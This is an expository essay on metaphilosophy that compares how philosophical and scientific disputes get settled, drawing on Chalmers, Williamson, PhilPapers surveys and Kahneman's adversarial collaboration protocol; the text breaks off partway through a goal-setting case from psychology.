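# Are philosophical disagreements harder to settle than scientific ones?

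## The argument that philosophy has no neutral court of appeal

Philosophical disagreements tend to last. Competent people still disagree about whether the mind is physical, whether anything makes moral claims true and whether human beings have free will, and much the same questions divided people two hundred years ago. Many scientific disagreements from that time have ended. Explaining this difference is a task for metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is, what it aims at and which methods it should use.

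Geologists who disagree about the age of a rock can normally settle the matter by having a laboratory measure how far the radioactive elements in a sample have decayed. Philosophers have no comparable test for whether a person can choose freely in a world where earlier events fix every later one, and they could agree on every brain scan and every law of physics and still disagree about the answer.

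The laboratory can end the geologists' dispute because both of them trusted the dating method before they knew the answer, and because the method does not depend on either of them being right. A neutral court of appeal is a test or standard that both sides accept as deciding between them and that presupposes neither view. The decay measurements are shared data, meaning claims that both sides accept as evidence before they know which side the claims support. The complaint is that philosophy has no neutral court of appeal and few shared data.

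### Adversarial collaboration and two kinds of intractability

The complaint bears directly on adversarial collaboration, a practice that some philosophers would like to borrow from the sciences. People who hold opposing views work together to test or clarify their dispute, under rules they agree on in advance. Usually the two camps design a study together and preregister it, recording their predictions and planned analyses before they collect the data. The Adversarial Collaboration Project, a University of Pennsylvania programme for disputes in the social and behavioural sciences, credits the idea to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. According to American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* (2025), Kahneman criticised the needless acrimony of scientific quarrels that follow no structure or standards in 2003. In September 2026, *Adversarial Collaboration in Philosophy*, by Kumar, Anderson and colleagues,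 urged philosophers to adopt the practice.

One speaker in *This Essay Should Not Have Been Written* (Anderson, McKinney and colleagues, 2026), a later comic dialogue by four members of that group, describes the method as a way of "solving otherwise intractable disagreements". "Intractable" can mean two things that are easily confused. A dispute is intractable in practice if competent people have long disagreed about it without moving towards agreement. It is intractable in principle if no reasoning or evidence available to both sides could settle it.

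Geologists argued for about half a century over whether continents move. In 1940 the dispute would have looked permanent, but in the 1960s measurements of the sea floor persuaded nearly all of them. So the age of a dispute is good evidence that it is intractable in practice, but poor evidence that it is intractable in principle. An adversarial collaboration might help with a dispute that is intractable only in practice, but if nothing available to both sides could settle the matter, opponents working together could at most discover that.

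### The argument in steps

Set out in order, the case for pessimism about philosophy runs like this:

1. People can settle a dispute only if they share data that bear on it, or a method that both trust to decide it.
2. Philosophers on opposite sides of a big question share too little of either.
3. When one side presses the other, they stop disputing the question and start disputing the method for answering it, and from there they go on to dispute what philosophy is.
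4. So philosophical disputes are harder to settle than scientific ones.
5. Adversarial collaboration needs a test that both sides accept beforehand. Philosophers have none to offer, so the practice has nothing to work with.

Some of these claims are philosophical and others are empirical. The opening premise, about what it takes to settle a dispute, is philosophical. It is open to doubt, since some disputes end when the parties discover that they meant different things by a word. How much philosophers share is an empirical question, but "too little" assumes a standard for how much is enough, which no survey supplies. The claim that disputes slide from the original question to method and then to the nature of philosophy is about how philosophers behave, so anyone can check it against real exchanges. The conclusion that philosophical disputes are harder to settle is empirical if "harder" means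 that they are settled more slowly or less often, and philosophical if it means that nothing could settle them. The obvious way to find out whether philosophers have any common ground for adversarial collaboration is to try it.

Scientists also disagree about method, but a geologist who distrusts one technique for dating rocks can check it against another. A philosopher who distrusts the use of intuitions, which are judgments about cases or principles that seem true to someone who has not inferred them from other beliefs, has to argue against the practice. Her argument will itself be philosophy, and her opponent may distrust it on similar grounds. In the most extreme cases, called deep disagreements, the parties also differ on the basic principles they would use to settle the matter.

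The pessimistic verdict on adversarial collaboration has some support from people who promote the method. In a 2026 guide, Heterodox Academy, which campaigns for open inquiry in universities, advises that such projects are likely to be less effective when a disagreement is mainly about values or when the parties disagree about what counts as valid evidence. It adds that conceptual and moral disagreements may still be promising if the parties can extract from them some empirical claims that both accept. This is much weaker than saying opponents have "nothing to work with", and the question becomes how much they can extract.

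### Premises that an opponent can deny cheaply

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that there has not been large convergence to the truth on the big questions of philosophy, though he accepts that philosophy makes progress. By convergence he means a rise over time in the share of a field that accepts the same answer to a question, and by "large" he means as large as in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology over the same period. He leaves out psychology and the social sciences because they have arguably converged less on their own big questions. This exclusion matters because the Adversarial Collaboration Project was set up for those fields. Even if philosophers turned out to do no worse than rival psychologists, Chalmers's contrast with physics would still stand.

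Chalmers begins his explanation with method. Mathematicians have proof, and natural scientists have observation and experiment. Both start from premises that nearly everyone in the field accepts, such as axioms or well-replicated observations, and can reach conclusions strong enough to surprise people. Philosophers hope to do the same with argument, but they mostly lack enough consensus premises to reach such conclusions. Chalmers defines a consensus premise as one that the community treats as undeniable, or as causing serious problems for anyone who denies it. He calls an argument decisive if it uses only such premises and equally secure inferences. Both terms are sociological and describe what a community accepts, so a consensus premise could be false.

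Philosophers do agree on some premises, including the results of mathematics and natural science and a few intuitions that hardly anybody rejects. But reaching a philosophical conclusion from these takes a further, bridging premise, which is often about as controversial as the conclusion. For instance, special relativity rules out a single present moment for the whole universe, which seems to refute presentism, the view that only the present exists. Chalmers lists this among the few cases in which science has come close to deciding a philosophical question, but even here presentists have modified their view rather than given it up.

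Free will offers a fuller example. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Incompatibilists hold that nobody could act freely if determinism were true, and compatibilists hold that people could. Let Anna be someone who signs a contract today. An incompatibilist may argue:

1. If determinism is true, the laws of nature and the state of the world before Anna's birth together entail that she signs.
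2. Anna has no choice about the laws, or about the state of the world before her birth.
3. If Anna has no choice about certain facts, and those facts entail another, then she has no choice about that other fact either.
4. Anna signs freely only if she has a choice about signing, that is, only if she could have done otherwise.
5. So if determinism is true, Anna does not sign freely.

A compatibilist who grants all four premises must accept the conclusion. She is sure that it is false, so she works backwards to find a premise to reject, and the link between freedom and the ability to do otherwise is a tempting candidate. Harry Frankfurt gave a reason for rejecting it. Suppose that a neuroscientist has secretly fitted Anna's brain with a device that will make her sign if she starts to waver. She does not waver, so the device never operates. Anna could not have done otherwise, yet she seems as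 responsible for her signature as anyone else would be. If the freedom in question is the kind that makes people responsible for what they do, it does not require the ability to do otherwise.

The compatibilist must now hold that Anna signs freely even though Anna could not have done anything else, which sounds odd. But her colleagues will go on publishing her work, whereas a geologist who rejects the laboratory's date must dispute decay rates that physicists have measured many times, and his colleagues will soon stop listening to him.

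Frankfurt's case does not refute incompatibilism either. The incompatibilist can concede that freedom does not need alternatives and say that it instead requires the agent to be the ultimate source of what she does. On this view, if determinism is true, the sources of Anna's signature lie in the world before her birth, so she still does not sign freely. Philosophers call this source incompatibilism, and Chalmers cites it as a typical example of a view that survives such arguments. Both sides have dropped cruder versions of their views and learned what they must accept to keep the rest, but they are no closer to agreeing on whether freedom and determinism are compatible. Chalmers calls this result sophisticated disagreement. He likens the surviving positions to a fractal, since arguments remove small fragments of philosophical space at every scale but rarely an entire region.

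Refuting a specific view is still an achievement. In an informal internet survey, Chalmers asked philosophers for arguments that nearly everyone in the field accepts as establishing their conclusions, and most of the candidates were arguments against fairly specific views. The best known is Edmund Gettier's case against defining knowledge as justified true belief. Philosophers can agree that this definition fails and still disagree widely about what knowledge is.

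One might object that scientists can save their theories in the same way. According to the Duhem-Quine thesis, a defender can square any scientific theory with any evidence by adjusting enough background assumptions. Chalmers replies that in practice scientists agree on certain inferences from evidence to theory and treat the patched-up theory as untenable, whereas philosophers will usually regard some revised version as respectable. He also does not think that many arguments together can succeed where one fails, because an opponent who can easily reject each argument can usually reject them all easily. His reply describes how the two communities behave, and its weakest part is the claim about combined arguments. Denials that are each easy to defend might be hard to defend together, and Chalmers himself allows that something like this happened to the sense-datum theory of perception, which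 holds that people directly perceive mental items and not physical objects.

Opponents may also share more than their positions suggest. *Where Intuitions Conflict* (Weinberg 2026) reports the work of Joshua Knobe, a philosopher at Yale, who argues from experimental research that the conflict often lies within each person. Someone who considers a thought experiment will often have opposing intuitions about it. If this holds for professional philosophers, compatibilists and incompatibilists might accept both intuitions as shared data and differ over which to explain away. A philosopher could still deny the premise about alternatives, but it would be wrong to say that the two camps start from different evidence.

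The premises may be easy to deny because philosophical claims are far from any data. Chalmers considers this among seven explanations, and he thinks it comes close to renaming the problem. Claims about the distant past and the very small are also far from observation, yet scientists come to agree on many of them. Mathematicians treat axioms and mathematical intuitions as their data, and it is unclear why philosophers have nothing equivalent. Chalmers suspects a mismatch between philosophical questions and human minds, but he thinks nobody has yet given a proper account of either. This is an important weakness in the argument in steps, which says that philosophers share too little evidence but doesn't explain why. Without an explanation, nobody can say whether the shortage is permanent.

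### Van Inwagen's ideal debate

Chalmers judges whether an argument is decisive by its standing in an actual community. In the lectures that became *The Problem of Evil* (2006), Peter van Inwagen instead proposed testing an argument in an imagined formal debate. According to the Gifford Archives' summary of the lectures, an ideal proponent presents the argument to ideal agnostics, who begin neutral about its conclusion. An ideal critic points out any weakness, and everyone has as much time as they need. The argument succeeds if the agnostics come to believe the conclusion, and otherwise it fails.

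The test is easier to pass than it sounds because its audience is agnostic. Unlike a committed compatibilist, an agnostic has no position to protect by rejecting a premise. Van Inwagen rejected other standards as too demanding, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *The Problem of Evil*. He nevertheless concluded that no argument for a substantive philosophical thesis passes even this one. Fischer and Tognazzini, in *Evil and Philosophical Failure*, find his reasoning puzzling. He objects to the stricter standards because no philosophical argument would meet them, but accepts the same result for his own.

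David Lewis also denied that philosophy has knockdown arguments, although Ballantyne (2013), in *Knockdown Arguments*, observes that philosophers often write as if they had produced one. Van Inwagen has gone further about metaphysics, the branch of philosophy concerned with the basic nature of reality. He writes that in metaphysics "there are no established facts to be learned", apart from facts about what people have thought (quoted in Daly, *Persistent Philosophical Disagreement*).

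Philosophers hear the arguments and go on disagreeing, but Chalmers does not think this supports van Inwagen's verdict that the arguments fail. Van Inwagen's test concerns ideal reasoners, and human beings are too far from ideal for their behaviour to show what ideal reasoners would do. An argument that divides philosophers might convince all of van Inwagen's agnostics. It might also give knowledge to those who accept it, even while their colleagues reject one of its premises.

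On an intermediate standard, an argument succeeds if it can persuade all competent agnostics, where competence is a level of rationality that many actual philosophers reach. Chalmers thinks the record of disagreement does count against philosophical arguments judged by this standard. Disagreement over the big questions seems about as common among the ablest philosophers as among the rest, so few arguments for positive answers can be meeting the standard. The record is strong evidence that the big disputes are intractable in practice, but it leaves open whether they are intractable in principle. Chalmers leaves this open too, and recommends that philosophers proceed on the working assumption that human beings can answer the big questions.

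He and Andy Clark argued for the extended mind, the thesis that objects outside the head, such as a notebook, can be part of a person's mind. He thinks these arguments may have persuaded more people than his arguments against physicalism did, and he connects this with how weak people's prior commitments on the subject were. This is only his impression, but if he is right, an adversarial collaboration begins with the people whom argument is least likely to persuade, and its effects may appear among undecided readers before they appear in either collaborator.

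### Williamson on neutral evidence

This argument assumes that scientists have the neutral ground philosophers lack. Timothy Williamson disputes that in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007). He rejects a principle he calls Evidence Neutrality, which Weatherson (2009) quotes in full in *Evidence Neutrality*: whether a proposition constitutes evidence is "in principle uncontentiously decidable", so that a community of inquirers can always come to common knowledge of what its evidence is. Williamson holds that no field of inquiry satisfies this principle.

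Williamson's view of evidence explains why. He holds that evidence consists of facts, and people can disagree about whether something is a fact. A scientist with faulty data believes that she has evidence when she has none, and a colleague may see this before she does. Philosophy has stranger cases, such as metaphysicians who deny that there are mountains and so will not accept the existence of the Matterhorn as evidence for anything. A thoroughgoing sceptic about reason accepts almost nothing that both sides could use. If evidence were only what every party accepts as evidence, one sufficiently stubborn extremist could deprive everyone else of evidence by refusing to accept it.

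Williamson argues that philosophers who hold to the principle end up treating psychological facts as their evidence. Suppose someone denies that Anna is responsible in Frankfurt's case. The others can fall back on a fact that the objector will grant, that people are inclined to judge her responsible. Both sides then share a datum, but it concerns people's judgments rather than Anna's responsibility. To conclude from it that Anna is responsible, the others need a further premise, which the objector can also deny.

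Two commentators have tried to save part of the principle. Weatherson distinguishes a weaker reading, on which inquirers can agree on which propositions are relevant to a question, from a stronger one, on which they can also agree on which answer each proposition supports. He maintains that the argument from extremists does not affect the weaker reading. He also recalls Lewis Carroll's fable of Achilles and the Tortoise, in which the Tortoise grants every premise that Achilles offers but never grants that the conclusion follows. Adding premises does not help, because the Tortoise lacks a rule for getting from premises to conclusion. Two people could therefore share all their evidence and still disagree about what to infer from it.

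Cloos (2009), in *Williamson on Evidence Neutrality*, gives a more everyday example. Two people agree that forty million Americans have no health insurance, but disagree about whether this supports reforming the health system. One thinks it does, while the other thinks it does not because a large share of the uninsured do not want cover. Cloos would have them go back a step and look for evidence about what uninsured people want, which they could hope to examine by ordinary statistical methods. This works in the example because the underlying disagreement is empirical. If they disagreed about how much weight to give an intuition, going back a step might only lead to another premise that one of them could deny.

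If Williamson is right, the argument in steps sets too high a standard by requiring a neutral court in the strict sense. Geologists settle disputes without a guarantee that they will always agree on what counts as evidence. They need only enough agreement on the question in front of them. A geologist who doubts a date can appeal to other measurements that nobody in the dispute has challenged. A philosopher who doubts a judgment about Anna can also appeal to logic, physics and other cases, but will often run out of unchallenged material sooner. The difference between the fields is then one of degree. Williamson's objection doesn't show that philosophers have enough in common, and how much they share may well vary as much among philosophical disputes as between philosophy and science.

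### Four questions to ask of a dispute

How much two camps share is then something to establish dispute by dispute. Four questions make the comparison possible.

1. What do both sides accept as data? The answer should come from what they accepted before the result was in, since people readily discover flaws in evidence once they see which side it favours.

2. Do they agree on what would count against each view? The two people in Cloos's example agreed on the number of uninsured and got nowhere with it. Opponents are better placed when each can name, in advance, a finding that would embarrass her own position.

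3. Did anyone move when the result came? Outright conversion is too strict a measure, even in science. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026), a study based on surveys and interviews with 29 scholars from 13 such projects, found that the most common outcome was a deeper understanding of the problem and not a clear winner. All 29 had completed their collaborations, so the sample leaves out the projects that broke down. A collaborator who becomes less confident, or gives up one version of her theory, has moved.

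4. Was what remained a dispute about fact, inference, method or aim? Before the laboratory reported, the geologists disagreed about a fact. People who accept the same evidence and draw different conclusions from it disagree about inference. Those who cannot agree whether judgments about Anna deserve any weight disagree about method. A disagreement about aim is one over what a good answer is supposed to do: one philosopher may want a theory of free will to capture what people ordinarily mean by the phrase, while another wants to know what would justify punishing somebody. These two could each be right about their own question, and what they still have to argue about is which of the questions deserves the attention.

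## How much philosophers and scientists disagree

The argument in steps assumes that philosophers agree less than scientists do. Chalmers expects this to seem plausible to anyone with some knowledge of both fields, but he adds that nobody can settle it without empirical evidence. He and David Bourget have twice surveyed professional philosophers about their views.

### The PhilPapers surveys

In November 2009 PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing, sent a questionnaire to the members of 99 leading philosophy departments in North America, Europe and Australasia. About 2,000 people received it and 47% returned it. Each of the 30 questions offered two to four answers. Respondents could accept an answer, lean towards it, or choose some other response, for instance that the question was too ambiguous.

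*Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* reports that only one answer had more than 80% support among philosophers, which was that a world exists outside the mind and scepticism about it is mistaken. Six other answers had more than 60%, including atheism at 73%. On the other 23 questions, no answer reached 60%. In ethics, 26% favoured deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules. Another 24% favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes, and 18% favoured virtue ethics, which starts from good character.

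A companion survey asked 727 people, most of them professional philosophers or holders of a doctorate, to predict these results. Bourget and Chalmers (2014), in *What do philosophers believe?*, report that philosophers have quite inaccurate beliefs about how opinion is spread in their profession, so anyone's impression of how much philosophers disagree deserves little trust.

For the larger 2020 survey, reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) invited 7,685 philosophers who worked in departments in six English-speaking countries or published in English from elsewhere. Of these, 1,785 (23%) completed it. All of them answered 40 main questions, and each of 60 further questions went to a random sixth of them, though anyone could volunteer to answer more. No answer to a main question reached 80%. Belief in a knowable external world came closest, with 79.5%, but respondents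 disagreed about the strongest reply to the sceptic, and no reply attracted more than 23%.

To measure how philosophers' views had changed, Bourget and Chalmers compared the 2009 results with the 2020 answers from 100 similar departments, because the full 2020 sample was much broader than the earlier one.

| Answer | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| There is an external world, and scepticism about it is mistaken | 81.6% | 83.2% |
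| Scientific realism (successful theories are roughly true) | 75.1% | 73.6% |
| Atheism | 72.8% | 74.2% |
| Compatibilism about free will | 59.1% | 62.8% |
| The mind is physical | 56.5% | 57.4% |
| Moral realism (there are moral facts) | 56.4% | 59.9% |
| Classical logic | 51.6% | 39.8% |
| Truth is correspondence to the facts | 50.8% | 44.4% |

They give such figures for 29 of the 30 shared questions. The leading answer in 2020 had gained support since 2009 on 13 of these and lost support on 16, and none had gained as much as four points. The losses are partly due to the 2020 questionnaire, which made it easier to endorse several answers at once. Classical logic, for example, lost twelve points while its rivals gained fewer than two, and most of the difference went to "other". Still, nothing in the table suggests that philosophers are converging on answers.

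Among philosophers who took part both times, most shifts were under two percentage points, which Bourget and Chalmers think fits the common impression that philosophers rarely change their views. These are net figures, so they would not change if two people swapped positions. The largest shift was on the trolley problem, in which a bystander can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one. The share who would divert it fell from 75% to 67%.

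### Convergence on old questions

Eleven years is a short time, and a survey of current debates is the wrong way to compare philosophy with science. *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* proposes a better method, which is to take the questions a field considered big at the start of a period and measure how far the field has converged on whichever answer leads at the end.

Starting from today's big questions would bias the result toward disagreement, because people stop listing a question once their field has answered it. A survey of what divides geologists now would leave out whether continents move, one of the most important things they have come to agree on. The PhilPapers questions have the same bias. Chalmers names eight that were also big questions in the past, including free will, God and the nature of mind. In 2009, only two of the eight had an answer that passed 60%. But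 even this list is biased, since a question that philosophers had settled in 1850 would probably not be on it.

For a measure of agreement at a given time, Chalmers suggests adapting a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and two people who each chose by tossing a coin would disagree half the time. If a field splits 60 to 40, two members picked at random disagree 48% of the time, and alpha is 1 − 0.48/0.50, or 0.04. If it splits 95 to 5, they disagree 9.5% of the time and alpha is 0.81. A modest majority therefore raises alpha very little. This helps Chalmers answer a possible objection, that scientists began with more agreement and so had less room to converge, because alpha rises most in fields that go from open dispute to near-consensus, as the sciences have often done.

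He grants that philosophers have moved a long way towards atheism and a little towards physicalism. He guesses that, if those moves were in the right direction, 10 to 20% more philosophers may have held true beliefs in 2009 about the big questions of 1809 than did in 1809.

Testing the comparison properly would have required surveying philosophers in 1809 and 1909, and physicists, chemists, biologists and mathematicians too. Chalmers had no such surveys and could only predict their results. So we have percentages for philosophers but only a prediction for scientists. That prediction is safe for many old questions, such as whether matter is made of atoms. But scientists have not agreed on how life began, and polled physicists are divided over how to interpret quantum mechanics.

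### Hilbert's problems and Russell's

Chalmers offers some evidence by comparing two lists of problems, one from mathematics and one from philosophy. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert listed 23 problems for his colleagues to work on. In 1912 Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy*, a short introduction to questions such as whether matter exists and what justifies reasoning from past cases to future ones. By Chalmers's count in 2014, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of Hilbert's problems and partly solved another seven. Philosophers had not reached universal agreement on any of Russell's problems, and had come close on almost none.

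Hilbert's eighth problem includes the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero, with consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. It was still a big question a century later, in 2000, when the Clay Mathematics Institute announced it as one of its prize problems. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls it the most classical and compelling of them. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof. The number of Hilbert's problems solved in full is still about ten, because the eighth also includes Goldbach's unproved conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

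The way mathematicians came to accept the proof is at least as telling as the tally. Alpöge wrote it in Lean, a language that allows a computer to check each step, and it runs to 17 million lines. A day later the volunteers who maintain Lean's library of mathematics, Mathlib, declared full confidence in it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four grounds:

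1. The hypothesis is stated correctly in Mathlib, where experts in number theory had vetted the wording.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and obtained the same output.
3. Two independent programs confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

These very strict checks are a neutral way to settle the question, because a mathematician who had bet against the Riemann hypothesis could endorse every one of them before knowing the results. They also produced agreement before understanding, since the Lean and Mathlib communities were still looking forward to work that would explain the proof's new ideas. Philosophers are in almost the opposite position. In what Chalmers calls sophisticated disagreement, they understand the issues better but still don't agree.

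Neither list is a fair sample of its field. Many of Hilbert's problems were precise enough to have a definite solution, and Hilbert believed that every mathematical problem could be settled one way or another. Russell was introducing beginners to some of the oldest questions in philosophy. Mathematics is also an extreme case, because most natural scientists have nothing like a proof checker.

Mathematicians have agreed less where Hilbert's questions border on philosophy. His first problem concerns the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen proved that the standard axioms of set theory, if they are consistent, can neither prove nor refute it. Everyone accepts this result, but there is no consensus on whether it solves Hilbert's problem. In the 2020 survey, 38% of the philosophers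 who answered thought that the hypothesis is determinately true or false, 29% thought that it is not, and the rest gave some other answer.

### Questions that left philosophy

Physics was once part of philosophy, and psychology, logic, linguistics and economics separated from it later. If questions stop counting as philosophy once somebody finds a reliable way to answer them, philosophers will seem never to answer anything, however much they achieve.

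Chalmers replies by starting the comparison in 1809 or 1909, after physics had separated from philosophy. The fields that separated later have answered only a small part of what philosophers then regarded as the big questions. Psychologists have not settled how mind and body are related, and linguists have not settled the deepest questions about meaning. Philosophers may converge less only because the successful parts of their subject keep becoming separate fields, but an objector who says this accepts that they do converge less.

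If questions leave philosophy once they are settled, the ones that remain will be unsettled. This explanation is incomplete, because it doesn't account for why free will remained a philosophical question and the motion of the planets did not. Unless this was luck, something about the questions themselves must have made the difference, and the history of which questions left philosophy doesn't show what it was.

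The objection is stronger against the idea that philosophical disputes are permanent. Questions have been moving from philosophy into science for two centuries, which suggests that calling a question philosophical is a poor guide to whether anyone will find evidence on it. Chalmers mentions that work has recently been making this move in formal semantics (the mathematical study of meaning in language) and the study of consciousness. Neither field has brought consensus on the biggest questions that preceded it.

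### Agreement on smaller claims

Bryan Frances and Daniel Stoljar argue that philosophers agree about far more than the famous disputes suggest, especially on smaller claims and on which theories are false. Chalmers grants much of this, but he doesn't count such claims as answers to the big questions.

Even Gettier's case against defining knowledge as justified true belief has not persuaded everyone. In the 2020 survey, 24% of those who answered accepted this definition or leaned towards it. Another 32% preferred a different analysis, and 31% thought knowledge has no analysis. So about 63% chose an answer that conflicts with the definition, which is less than the 72% who favoured scientific realism, a broad positive doctrine. Some respondents may have read "justified true belief" loosely enough to include repaired versions. If they did not, fewer philosophers accept one of the best-known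 refutations in the subject than its reputation suggests.

Other agreement is so complete that it hardly shows up in surveys. In 2020, 95% of respondents accepted that some adult humans are conscious, and 89% accepted that some cats are. Philosophers also tacitly agree about which positions deserve discussion, and a questionnaire drawn from live debates would not record that agreement. *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect* (Helton 2024) reports Liam Kofi Bright's observation that academic philosophers almost never defend dismantling industrial society, although the position is coherent and has something to be said for it.

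Philosophers still disagree more than scientists on big questions, but this background of agreement makes that difference weaker evidence that opponents share too little to work with. Two philosophers who disagree about consciousness may agree on whether nearly every human being and most animals are conscious, and could start from there.

### Whether surveys measure real disagreement

Herman Cappelen questions whether surveys are good evidence of disagreement, because whether two people tick the same box may not show whether they agree. For example, a compatibilist might use "free" to mean that nobody is coercing her, while an incompatibilist uses it to mean that she is the ultimate source of her actions. The two could then accept all of each other's claims. Chalmers himself thinks disputes about free will are often partly verbal in this way.

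Some of the survey results encourage such doubts:

- On whether time really passes, 58% of respondents in 2009 chose neither of the two standard theories, and this figure includes people who skipped the question or did not know the subject well enough.
- Answers to the trolley problem in 2020 differed by about 12 points depending on whether respondents had first considered a related case, in which saving the five means pushing a man off a footbridge.
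- Among specialists in the philosophy of religion who picked a side, 78% were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers. The measured level of agreement therefore depends heavily on whom one counts as the field.

None of this comes close to explaining the disagreement away. Bourget and Chalmers tested nine other preselected pairs of related questions for order effects and found none that survived correction for the number of tests. When they reweighted the answers to match the profession's mix of genders and specialities, few results moved by more than three points. In Chalmers's experience, a substantive dispute usually remains after philosophers clarify their terms. A misunderstanding about a word could inflate the split over free will, but it is much less likely to explain the split between theists and atheists.

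The surveys are therefore fair evidence that many of the big disputes are intractable in practice, but they cannot show that any is intractable in principle, because respondents report only which answer they favour. In 2014, for example, the Riemann hypothesis was still unproved 114 years after Hilbert included it in his list of problems. A poll of mathematicians that year would have accurately recorded the lack of a proof, but it would not have shown whether a proof was possible.

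Agreement can also be misleading. Chalmers suggests that philosophers may have come to agree that all people are equal because the societies around them did. If so, their agreement is welcome, but it does not show that philosophical argument settled the question.

### Whether philosophers should want to agree

Chalmers regrets the lack of agreement because a community split on a question does not collectively know the answer, even if some of its members do. Collective knowledge is a large part of what makes the natural sciences impressive.

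Helton doubts that philosophers should hope for lasting agreement. She imagines two communities, each with thousands of members at any time and a tradition lasting centuries or even millennia. In the convergent community, nearly everyone agrees on the core questions and argues only about details. They might all be compatibilists, for example, but disagree about why compatibilism is true. Members of the divergent community defend almost every possible position, including the view that they themselves do not exist, and each generation overturns what the previous one took for granted. Helton's intuition is that something is philosophically wrong with the convergent community, while the divergent one might be flourishing. She concludes that, in at least some areas of philosophy, lasting agreement on the core questions is a sign of a defect. The agreement itself need not be the defect, since something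 else, such as closed-mindedness, might cause both.

Helton considers several ways of explaining the intuition away. People may just prefer the kind of philosophy they are used to, but many philosophers find the present disagreement embarrassing and would like it to end. Readers may assume that somebody is suppressing dissent, but Helton stipulates that nobody is and finds that the intuition remains. The members may also regard their detailed disputes as the central questions, in which case they do disagree about what matters to them. Helton answers that they have then neglected deep questions for shallow ones.

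The most serious reply is that good arguments might have persuaded the members. Helton accepts that this could happen in a small school of thought, but finds it hard to believe of thousands of people over many centuries. She draws on work by Sarah McGrath and Thomas Kelly, who argue that careful reasoners with different starting points need not reach the same conclusions. Many philosophers would be sympathetic to this view. In the 2020 survey, 70% of those who answered said that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree.

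Helton thinks that if the convergent community might be ideal in a way we merely fail to imagine, philosophy's present methods are probably unfit for reaching rational agreement. If they were fit, we could probably picture, at least roughly, how greatly improved versions of them would bring philosophers to agree, much as Leonardo da Vinci could sketch flying machines centuries before anyone could build one. She calls this view philosophical primitivism. It implies that philosophers today resemble investigators before the rise of science, and that no amount of skill with their current tools would bring success. Helton finds this so unattractive that she would rather give up agreement as an ideal.

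Her argument relies heavily on the example of Leonardo, and other examples support the opposite conclusion. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte said that people would never learn the chemical composition of the stars. Within thirty years astronomers were working it out from starlight. Comte's failure of imagination showed only that the science of his day lacked one technique, not that it was hopeless. Chalmers similarly says that progress in philosophy may require new methods and perhaps "a conceptual revolution or two", all within human powers.

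The intuition may also come partly from how Helton describes the case. In one of her examples, the members of a community agree that morality is entirely a matter of maximising pleasure, a view most philosophers reject, and she does not give the arguments that persuaded them. A community might seem much less defective if it had argued for a thousand years and then settled on the reader's own view, for reasons the reader could follow.

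Even if Helton is right, philosophers still agree less than mathematicians do, but this may not count as a failure. Whether it does depends on the aim of philosophy, which she suggests might be to know how different views and commitments fit together. In Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 survey, 56% of respondents chose understanding as the most important aim of philosophy and 42% chose truth or knowledge, with more than one answer allowed. If the aim is understanding, two opponents who finish a joint project still disagreeing, but able to say exactly which commitments divide them, have partly achieved it.

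## Joint experiments by rival psychologists

Most of the well-documented adversarial collaborations come from psychology and neighbouring social sciences, where opponents can usually collect data that bear on their dispute. But Chalmers left these fields out of his comparison because they have converged less than physics or biology. They therefore offer a fair test of how much a joint experiment can do when nobody doubts that experiments are relevant.

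### Kahneman's protocol

Kahneman became interested in the method through disagreements with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in a visual effect they were studying. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, he recalls designing an experiment that he thought she could not explain. She agreed beforehand that the result he expected would contradict her theory. He got that result, but within minutes she had reconciled it with her view. This happened several times. Then she designed a test of his theory, and he explained away the unfavorable result too, joking that an unwelcome result adds 15 points to a person's IQ.

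His explanation is that before a result is in, people reason forward from their theory, and the extra assumption that would save the theory is hard to find. Once they know the result, they can work backwards to that assumption, so they can break an agreement in good faith. The compatibilist who searches an argument for a premise to reject is doing much the same thing.

Kahneman drafted a protocol to deal with this problem. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, published a version that they had revised after a difficult project of their own. It runs roughly as follows:

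1. State the dispute. Someone who is tempted to publish a critique proposes joint research instead. The Adversarial Collaboration Project adds that each side should describe the other's position in terms the other accepts as fair.
2. Appoint an arbiter. If the theoretical differences are deep, or the two laboratories work very differently, a colleague whom both sides trust coordinates the project, rules on disagreements and collects the data.
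3. Agree on a test and record the predictions. Each side looks for results that would change its mind at least to some extent, and says in advance how it would interpret a result it does not expect. The arbiter keeps the record.
4. Fix the rules for publication. Everyone agrees beforehand to sign the article. The arbiter controls the data, has the casting vote on where to publish, and may publish with one side if the other stops cooperating.
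5. Run the test. Both sides accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may then propose one more. They work to deadlines, because delay breeds discord.
6. Publish together. The arbiter can write up the results and the conclusions that everyone accepts. If the parties still disagree, each adds a separate discussion, at a length they have agreed in advance.

The extra experiments are the cleverest part, because a psychologist whose prediction failed can turn an excuse into a new prediction, which may also fail.

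### Participation in goal setting

Mellers and her colleagues presented the method as new, but a few months later they acknowledged in an *Erratum* (2001) that Edwin Locke had told them of a similar, earlier collaboration. Locke had served as the third party between two "antagonists", Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, and the three had published the work in 1988 as *Resolving Scientific Disputes by the Joint Design of Crucial Experiments by the Antagonists*.

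Latham and Erez studied motivation at work and got conflicting results on whether people do better when they help set their own goals. In Latham's experiments, people who simply received a goal did as well as people who helped choose one, provided the goals were equally hard. In Erez's experiments, people were less committed to assigned goals and performed worse.

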